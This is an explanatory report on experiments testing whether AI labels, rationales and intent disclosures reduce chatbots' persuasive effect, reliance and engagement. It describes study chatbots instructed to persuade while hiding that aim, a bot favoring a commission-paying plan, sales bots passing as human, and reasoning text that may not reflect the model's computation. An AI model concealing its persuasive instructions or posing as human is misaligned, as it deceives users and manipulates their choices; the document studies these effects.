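# Does explaining an AI's reasoning make it less persuasive or engaging?

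## What an AI can disclose and how its influence is measured

An AI system that gives advice can also tell people that it is a machine, why it recommends what it does, how it reached that recommendation, or whose interest the advice serves. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have run experiments on the effects of such disclosures, particularly whether people then change their minds less, follow the advice less, or stop using the system.

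Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone plans to take, and the chatbot recommends Plan B. Along with the recommendation it could display any of these:

- An identity label, which states that the speaker is an AI or that an AI wrote the text.
- A rationale, meaning reasons in support of the answer. Plan B covers the data this customer uses and costs $4 a month less.
- A reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text the model wrote before its answer, in full or in summary.
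- A recommendation explanation, a short message about why this item reached this person, such as "because you often travel abroad."
- An intent disclosure, which states what the chatbot's operator has instructed it to achieve, for whom, or by what method. Here it would reveal that the seller of Plan B pays a commission and that the chatbot's instructions favor that plan.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, distinguish identity labels from intent disclosures because a label identifies the source of a message but not its purpose. For example, a customer can know that an adviser is a machine without knowing that a commission is involved. The two are easy to confuse because regulators tend to group both under "transparency."

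Rationales and reasoning traces also need separating because neither is guaranteed to show what produced the answer. In older rule-based expert systems, a trace could be a literal record. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, describe explanations that listed the chain of rules the program had applied. With language models, however, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point to evidence that the intermediate text need not reflect the model's computation, or even make sense to a reader, for the final answer to be right. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of that text instead of the text itself. A rationale may be even further removed from the computation, because a model can write one for an answer that it or another model has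 already given. So an experiment that shows people "the AI's reasoning" may be testing a raw trace, a summary, or a justification written afterward.

### What the experiments count

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Researchers need a comparison group to show that the communication caused the change, because people's opinions drift and answering the same question twice can shift the answer. The persuasion effect is the change in attitude or choice that a message causes, measured against that group.

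Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 people to four equal groups, and everyone rates Plan B from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with the bot. The first group chats about gardening, the second gets the recommendation alone, the third gets it with a rationale, and the fourth gets it with the commission disclosed. Average ratings rise by 1 point in the gardening group, 9 with the recommendation alone, 12 with the rationale and 5 with the commission disclosed. Subtracting the gardening group's 1 point of drift leaves persuasion effects of 8, 11 and 4 points.

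The surviving share is the effect with disclosure divided by the effect without it. For the commission it is 4/8, or 50%. For the rationale it is 11/8, or about 138%, so the reasons added influence. The ratio is unreliable when the effect without disclosure is small, and it depends on having the gardening group. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no such group, since all their participants talked with a persuasive chatbot. Any drift cancels out in the difference between two disclosures, but a ratio of raw before-and-after shifts relies on the assumption that drift was close to zero.

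A change in someone's rating also doesn't mean they will act differently. For this reason, the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured attitudes and political behavior separately, comparing people who had talked with an AI against a control group on each.

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. To measure it, the researcher in the invented experiment gives the second and third groups ten fictional customers each. Every customer has two possible plans, one cheaper than the other. Participants pick a plan, see the chatbot's pick, and then pick again. The chatbot is right about seven customers and wrong about three. Afterward, participants rate their trust, and the researcher tracks who comes back.

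| Outcome | What the researcher records | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Final picks that match the advice | 61% | 72.5% |
| Reliance on right advice | The same, for the seven right recommendations | 70% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | The same, for the three wrong ones | 40% | 55% |
| Trust | Average rating from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Engagement | People who open the chatbot again within a month | 30% | 26% |

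The numbers are made up so that the rows show different effects, as can happen in real data. In this example, giving reasons makes people follow the advice more, including the bad advice, while their stated trust stays the same and fewer of them return.

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behavior, whereas they treat trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things from the other party. A person in a hurry, for example, may follow an adviser they do not much trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people follow good advice and reject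 bad advice.

Researchers have people choose once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, because a final choice that matches the advice is weak evidence that the person followed it. Someone who already preferred Plan B would agree with a chatbot that recommended it without having been influenced. With the first choice recorded, researchers can compute how often people switch to the advice after initially choosing something else. They can also distinguish people who chose the wrong plan from the start from those whom the chatbot talked out of the right one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design of this kind.

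It suits questions with a right answer and a single moment of decision, but much chatbot use involves neither. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to record when a person accepts an assistant's argument but rejects its recommendation, or the reverse. They suggest looking at what happened to the person's goal, weeks later if necessary, which few experiments on disclosure do.

Engagement covers starting, continuing or returning to use an AI system, and is measured by replies, clicks, plays or time spent. Laboratory studies capture only part of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded the number of messages and time in the chat, but required participants to complete two rounds of conversation before moving on. They acknowledge that this design cannot show whether a disclosure stops people from starting a conversation.

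### "No effect" and "a small effect"

Researchers in this field have several times found that a disclosure made no significant difference. Alone, such a result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero, and a real effect can easily produce the same result when the sample is too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a single psychology journal, and almost all of them had drawn that conclusion from a nonsignificant test.

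An equivalence test can show that an effect is small, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, preferably before collecting data, and sets it as a bound on each side of zero. The researcher then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower bound and, separately, the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound. If both are rejected, the researcher concludes that the difference is too small to matter by that standard. With each test at the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

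Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, compared about 500 people who saw a prominent AI label with about 500 who saw none. They counted the groups as equivalent if their attitudes differed by less than 3.7 points in either direction on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the groups passed the test. The unlabeled chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points, and the data are still compatible with a loss of nearly 2 points, or roughly 16% of that shift. The question remains open for readers who would care about a loss of that size.

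*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two forms of AI help for people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 86.7% with one form and 82.0% with the other. The difference was not reliable, but one of the two equivalence tests also failed (p = .468), so the experiment supports neither the conclusion that the two forms differ nor the conclusion that they are about the same.

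Ruling out small effects takes a lot of people. By Lakens's figures, if the true effect is zero, an experiment needs 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of half a standard deviation or more (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread). It needs 429 per group for a fifth of a standard deviation, and 1,713 for a tenth. A study with 50 people per group that reports no effect of a disclosure therefore provides very little information about modest effects.

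### When reasons improve decisions

An explanation that makes people follow an AI more may leave them better or worse off. Nunes and Jannach list convincing users to try or buy something and helping them decide well as separate purposes of explanations. How often the AI is right partly determines which purpose an explanation achieves.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises users' accuracy by *a* when the AI is right, and lowers it by *b* when the AI is wrong. The net change in accuracy is

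*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). On average, the explanation helps when *p* is above this value and hurts when *p* is below it.

In the invented phone experiment, giving reasons raised the share of users who followed right advice from 70% to 80%, so *a* is 10 points. It also raised the share who followed wrong advice from 40% to 55%. With only two plans to choose from, anyone who follows wrong advice gets the answer wrong, so *b* is 15 points. The chatbot was right 70% of the time, so giving reasons raised users' accuracy by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points. The effect would be zero if the chatbot were right 15/25, or 60%, of the time. If it had been right only half the time, the same reasons would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

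Real values of *a* and *b* are harder to estimate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one type of data, explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of people who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. On these figures, *a* is 4.7 points, *b* is 2.3, and explanations help overall whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time. But the reported uncertainty range for the change in overriding wrong advice runs from a loss of roughly 8.5 points to a gain of 4.4. A loss of 8.5 points would raise the break-even accuracy to around 64%, while a gain of 4.4 would leave no break-even point, because explanations would help whether or not the AI was right.

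The formula also counts every error the same, which is more appropriate for choosing a phone plan than for making decisions about cancer. As AI systems become more accurate, an explanation that merely persuades people will score increasingly well on average accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake.

### Why disclosure could push either way

The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed long before chatbots, distinguishes two routes by which a message changes an attitude. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. Which route dominates depends on whether people are motivated and able to think about the message. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine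 ad with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality had more effect on students who felt involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who did not.

A rationale can persuade by either route. A customer who reads it closely can treat the reasons as evidence, accepting the advice if they are good and rejecting it if they are poor. For a customer who is tired or knows nothing about phone plans, the mere presence of reasons can signal competence. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who were apparently using rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. This pattern would make *b* large. Checking reasons takes effort and some knowledge of the subject,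 and without those, a wrong answer with four reasons may look better than a wrong answer with none. The route also matters for lasting influence, because in this model attitudes formed by the central route tend to persist longer and resist later counterarguments.

Disclosures of intent draw on a different body of theory. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people develop knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics and use it to cope with them. In this report, persuasion knowledge means a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and by what means. This awareness can change how a person interprets the same words. "Plan B covers the data you use" sounds like help from a neutral adviser and like a sales pitch from one on commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, however, that a disclosure adds little where the intent to persuade was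 already obvious.

Warned people may also argue back. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, review evidence that forewarning encourages counterarguing, and that it works better when people have time to prepare between the warning and the message. A notice that appears as the chat opens leaves them almost no time to do so. Petty and Cacioppo say a forewarning can change both how hard people think and in which direction. If it mainly makes them think harder, an adviser with strong arguments should lose less influence by admitting its purpose than one with weak arguments.

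Jack Brehm's theory of psychological reactance, published in 1966, implies a harsher response. People value their freedom to choose and are motivated to restore it when they feel someone is threatening it. Fransen and colleagues describe the reaction as a mixture of anger and counterarguing, and stress that it can occur even when the advice is in the person's own interest. It can also move people away from what the message recommends. In the phone experiment, customers would then rate Plan B lower after the chat than the gardening group does, and the surviving share would be below zero. Persuasion knowledge alone can lead a customer to discount a sales pitch without anger, so experimenters who want to know which process is at work ask about anger separately.

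## Telling people that the speaker is a machine

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to be labelled as AI, and two bills before the US Congress in 2023 would have required labels on AI-generated content, but neither passed. One aim of such rules is to make people think more critically about what they read. If labels do that, an AI-written argument should persuade people less when it is labelled.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rate it again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They picked policies on which few people have firm opinions, such as paying salaries to college athletes, so that the messages would have some persuasive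 effect for a label to reduce. One group was told that an expert AI model had generated the information, and another that a policy expert had written it. A third group read the same text with no author named.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human-expert group), so the lack of a difference wasn't due to people overlooking or disbelieving the labels. In the unlabeled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the AI label changed many people's beliefs about the author.

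Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in opinion by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The experiment had no group that read something unrelated, but if opinions drifted little on their own, the text kept about 100% of its persuasive effect when labeled, and the data are compatible with roughly 82% to 120%. This comparison matters most for a labeling law, since most proposals would leave human-written text unlabeled.

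The AI label did 1.04 points worse than the human-expert label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, and both intervals lie within 3 points of zero, so the labels were equivalent by that standard. But 3 points is almost a third of the whole effect, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller loss could matter in an election.

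They also checked whether the result varied with party, education, age, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI. It varied only with age, with older participants reacting worse to the AI label than to the human one. The label also called the AI model an "expert," so some readers may have distrusted the machine but been reassured by that word. The experiment can't separate the two reactions.

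Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, got a similar result in conversation. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, some other belief that most experts reject. They then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue them out of it. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the supposed identity of the speaker nor a more human-like tone made a significant difference.

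The human comparison was weaker here, because "expert" only implies a human. When participants in the expert group later commented on the chat, 45% used language showing they thought the speaker was a person, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7% in the AI group), but the result was the same when the researchers counted every dropout as someone who had not changed their mind.

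Two similar experiments found that identity did matter. In *Artificial Influence?*, a study of 1,690 people, Goel and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT talk with Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. They introduced it as ChatGPT, as an expert on the topic, or as a fellow survey respondent who disagreed. The "expert" reduced people's certainty significantly more than the "fellow respondent" did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not reduce it significantly more than the "fellow respondent". This doesn't show that the "expert" was more persuasive than ChatGPT under its own name, because one comparison can reach significance while another just misses it. But the expert's advantage over an ordinary person does suggest that expertise mattered more than being human.

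The other experiment, by Ballot and colleagues, involved 554 people and COVID-19 conspiracy theories. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, reports that the chatbot reduced belief more when people thought it was human. The full title of what appears to be the same work, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, adds that they do so "not because of but despite being perceived as AI." Boissin's experiment was larger, but its "expert" was a vaguer stand-in for a human, so it doesn't overturn Ballot's result. The safest conclusion is that an AI label reduced an argument's influence little or not at all in most of these tests, but did reduce it in at least one.

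Lower trust in AI may not make people harder to mislead, either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. Warning readers beforehand about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas debunking the article's claims did.

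### Health advice, science posts and headlines

Labels seem to have a larger negative effect when researchers ask people to rate the content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the headlines entirely, not that the headlines were false. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects on anything else.

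People also rate medical advice lower when it is labeled as coming from AI. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated advice that carried one of three labels: human, AI, or human with AI. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation each, but did not change ratings of how easy the advice was to understand. Reliability and empathy ratings were no higher when the label said that a human was also involved.

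*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read a public health message generated by AI. Those who knew this from the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information. Readers who were not told did not suspect AI, but when they found out afterward, they saw the source as much less trustworthy and less transparent. Disclosure at the start preserved the institution's credibility. Comparing a labeled message with an unlabeled one therefore overstates the harm of disclosure if readers are likely to find out later.

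In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four based on health rumors. Each post appeared with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI." With the notice, people found the accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, and the false ones more credible. If this result holds up, such labels make people worse at telling truth from falsehood.

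Lin and Zhang suggest that the label prompts stereotypes of machines as objective, which helps false claims that look factual, and as cold, which hurts careful explanations. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgment, which would move their ratings toward the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to select accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that they found hard to believe, so this shift would lower ratings of the accurate posts and raise ratings of the false ones. The study also used only eight posts, and in Altay and Gilardi's much larger experiments the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike. The crossover justifies testing labels on both true and false content, but it isn't yet enough evidence to expect that labels generally help misinformation.

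Labels on images have a clearer effect. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. The drop in belief makes sense because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so the label removes most of the reason to believe the claim. A label gives less reason to doubt a written argument, such as a case for importing cheaper drugs, because the premises are the same whoever wrote it.

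### Sales calls, freight offers and a cooperation game

Participants in these survey experiments had agreed to read or chat, so a label was unlikely to stop them from paying attention. People who answer a sales call are freer to hang up. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

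Calls also became much shorter. Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though its competence was the same. The drop in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so immediate hang-ups don't fully explain it.

Experience with AI and later disclosure both softened the loss. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) that the researchers disclosed the chatbot's identity to some customers after the conversation and to others only after they had bought something. Late disclosure protects sales but disadvantages the customer, because someone who learns after paying that the seller was a machine can no longer use that fact to decide whether to listen.

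A more recent field experiment found a much smaller negative effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made drivers more likely to respond, lengthened conversations and increased drivers' intention to accept orders, with gains of roughly 5.6% to 26.9%. It also offset some of the negative effect of disclosure.

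The 80% and 11% figures are hard to compare because one measures purchases and the other measures responses, which come earlier and require less commitment. A driver looking for work also has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving an unexpected sales call. Luo's chatbots made highly structured calls before most people had talked with a capable AI system, so his figure is a poor guide to the effect of labeling a current assistant.

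The idea that openness generally causes such losses is called the "transparency–efficiency tradeoff." It comes from Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some participants played with a human and some with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

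People who thought the algorithm was human cooperated with it more than people cooperated with actual humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds. When people knew they were playing with a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which eliminated the bot's advantage. The gap did not appear clearly in the first round, but it was significant by the second, and experience did not close it. The bot's own learning may have helped to keep cooperation low, because S++ lowers its expectations when its partner defects and is then less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

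The researchers also tried an honest remedy, telling another 190 participants that they were playing with a bot and that the data suggested people did better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved much like those told only that it was a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that society may have to decide how much efficiency to give up for transparency. They note that a bot cannot ask each person's permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so permission would have to come from a general policy. However, their design exaggerates what a bot would gain by staying silent. The researchers told participants in the "opaque" condition that the bot was human, so the ten points are the difference between telling the truth and lying. People who were told nothing about their partner might be unsure whether it was human.

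Being unsure whether a partner is using an AI doesn't seem to harm trust or cooperation much. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes newer experiments in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

### Replies meant to comfort

Emotional support is a harder test for a labeled AI because much of the support's value may come from who offers it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who actually wrote a supportive message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they realized that a message came from an AI. *Third-party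 evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes what appears to be the same study and reports that AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when both were accurately labeled, so the label removed the AI's advantage.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which an AI wrote every reply but the researchers attributed it to either a human or an AI. People rated the human-attributed replies as more empathic, mostly because of replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Ratings also fell when people suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI. As Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out, people think AI cannot feel or care, and those qualities make support effective. Someone who holds this view will think "I feel terrible for you" is false when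 it is labeled as coming from an AI, because it is partly a claim about the speaker. The label matters much less for a reply that helps the reader understand what has gone wrong.

Ratings of a labeled AI's replies don't show whether people would choose to keep using it, and most of these experiments assigned people a source. Rubin and colleagues also offered a choice, and people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. The title of a 2026 paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gives the same result.

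### When a label matters

Most of these results could be explained if a label matters only when people thought the speaker was probably human and were listening, trusting or cooperating partly for that reason. A label should matter little to people who already know they are using a chatbot, which may be why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political chatbot lost no measurable influence when it was labelled. It should also matter little when the argument is persuasive regardless of who makes it.

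Gallegos's experiment separates the two conditions. Many readers of the unlabeled message thought a human had written it or were unsure, and the AI label changed that. Their attitudes still shifted by about the same amount, presumably because the evidence in the message persuaded them. In the sales calls, by contrast, customers wanted a knowledgeable and sympathetic person and learned from the announcement that they didn't have one. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts roughly this difference, because the label is a simple cue that counts for less when people are weighing the arguments. The 2026 review of medical deepfakes mentions a more direct test by Ji and Zhang, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive and strong arguments partly made up for it.

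The explanation may also account for the different results on perceived accuracy. A headline contains no argument, and few readers can check medical advice for themselves, so in both cases readers have to rely on what they think of the source. Gallegos's participants had a full message to judge, and the label did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was.

Two results fit less well. Fewer drivers responded to a declared chatbot, even though the load of freight paid the same whoever called about it. Long's readers retained less of the same health information when it had an AI label. Both results would make more sense if a label can also reduce how much attention people pay. People who hang up or skim miss the argument, so experiments that keep them in the chat may underestimate how much a label reduces an assistant's effectiveness in ordinary use.

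Ballot's result is harder to explain away, since people were discussing evidence with a chatbot and still responded better when they thought it was human. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people wrote more to a chatbot introduced as a human research assistant than to an identical one introduced as a chatbot, although most of them suspected that both were machines. If an introduction can affect people who don't believe it, then telling people that the speaker is a machine can't work only by correcting a false belief. The study had only 22 participants, though, so it is weak evidence for this.

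Averages across many studies also do not settle whether labels matter. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behavior, although AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. An average difference of zero could mean that labels never matter, or that they matter a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. AI affected behavior more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats. This is consistent with the idea that a human partner matters more in a conversation than behind a written message.

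The experiments also differ in country, year, medium and outcome, and any of these could explain a pattern that seems to be about arguments and human value. A proper test would vary both within one experiment. Researchers could give people strong arguments, weak arguments or a plea for sympathy, from a speaker they either do or don't initially take for a human. They would then need to choose at random which people are told that the speaker is a machine, and let people leave.

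### What the label leaves out

None of these labels explains the machine's reasoning. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues distinguish being open about how a machine thinks from being open about what it is, and they tested only the second. Their evidence for a "transparency–efficiency tradeoff" therefore covers only disclosure of the bot's identity. They suggest that future experiments could describe the bot's learning abilities and its tendency to cooperate. Players who knew that S++ rewards cooperation and punishes prolonged defection would have a selfish reason to cooperate with it, which they don't get from being told only that it is a bot. Disclosing the bot's strategy might therefore even raise cooperation, although disclosing its identity lowered it.

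Readers of the policy messages lacked different information. All three groups saw the same arguments, so in one sense they all had reasons. But they learned only after giving their final ratings that Gallegos and colleagues had prompted GPT-4o to persuade people to support a particular position, using evidence and expert endorsements.

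## A political chatbot that reveals its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave some people this kind of information before the conversation began. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw a plain chat window, some saw an AI label, and some saw the label along with the bot's aim and part of its prompt. The third group's opinions shifted about half as much as those of the other two.

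### What each group saw

The prompt came from a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers compared people's opinions afterward with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation. Of the persuasion strategies they tested, which included storytelling and appeals to moral values, supplying a lot of new information worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim.

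Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the information prompt word for word with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Under this prompt, the model has to win support for a given policy, or strengthen it if the person already agrees. It should lead with facts and research the person is unlikely to know, and it must not reveal that it is trying to persuade. The researchers chose 60 policies that had all produced fairly large shifts in the earlier experiments, because a disclosure can't reduce an effect that isn't there. The results therefore apply only to topics on which a chatbot can change people's minds.

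Participants answered three questions about their policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the bot, and answered the questions again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The bot's server had no record of which disclosure each participant had seen, so the bot could not adjust its arguments to match.

The label group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat. The intent group saw the same card, but they also read in a highlighted box that the bot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had instructions not to mention this. Below the box was the first part of the prompt, followed by a note that the bot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change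 your opinion."

### Less persuasion, more arguing back

| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | Label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Arguing back mentally (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the bot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
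| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Warmth toward the bot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalizing the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The first row gives raw before-and-after changes. The others are estimates from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statistical models for someone who started with a neutral view of the policy.

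After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the intent disclosure reduced the bot's persuasive effect by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). If opinions would have changed little on their own, the shift with disclosure was about half as large as the shift without it. The reduction was similar for the more persuadable half of the policies (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2 points).

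As with attitudes, the label alone made no meaningful difference to warmth or perceived manipulation. Equivalence tests ruled out differences as large as 5.2 points for warmth and 0.4 points for perceived manipulation. The label added little information, since 98% of the people who saw no label knew they had talked with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Only 79% of the intent group later recalled the intent disclosure. If it affected only those people, the loss among them was about 8.6 points. But this figure could be too high, because some people may have read the disclosure, become more guarded and then forgotten it.

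The other outcomes fit Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model. Participants in the intent group were more aware of the persuasion attempt and argued back more. A search of the transcripts found explicit disagreement, such as "not convinced," from 15.5% of the intent group and about 7% of each other group. Anger rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. Attitudes still moved toward the bot's position, so the study shows little sign of the angry backlash that reactance theory predicts. However, the researchers measured all these reactions after the final attitude questions, so people who had already decided that they disagreed may have remembered arguing more.

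The disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable. This may not happen to an open campaign, because the card exposed an attempt at concealment. Participants could have objected to the concealment even if they didn't mind campaigning by chatbot.

People in the intent group did not leave the chat sooner. They wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group with no disclosure, so the bot did not lose influence because people left early. They enjoyed the conversation slightly less. Of the 1,025 people who reached either card, five quit while it was on screen (four in the intent group), and another ten quit before the chat began (six in the intent group). But the participants were paid, so the experiment cannot show how many voters would ignore an unsolicited message from a campaign.

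### Which part of the card mattered

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say they cannot separate the parts of the intent disclosure, which revealed the bot's aim, its method and the order to hide its aim. Participants could read about that order in both the highlighted box and the quoted prompt. Someone who learns that a campaign wanted to hide its purpose may reasonably suspect that it is hiding other things, such as evidence against the policy. Some of the 6.8 points may therefore be a penalty for dishonesty.

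Awareness of the aim seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. People who saw no disclosure already tended to agree that the bot was trying to persuade them, with an average of 4.63 on a scale where 4 is neutral. The disclosure raised this average by a modest 0.57 points, while the bot's influence halved. Knowing the aim from the start may matter more than working it out during the chat, or something else on the card may have mattered.

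Participants also rated how deceived they felt. The average was 1.78 out of 7 with no disclosure and 2.02 with the intent disclosure, which seems to be evidence against the idea that people penalized the bot for dishonesty. But participants read about the bot's secret instructions on the card before the bot could act on them, so they could have trusted it less because of those instructions without feeling deceived.

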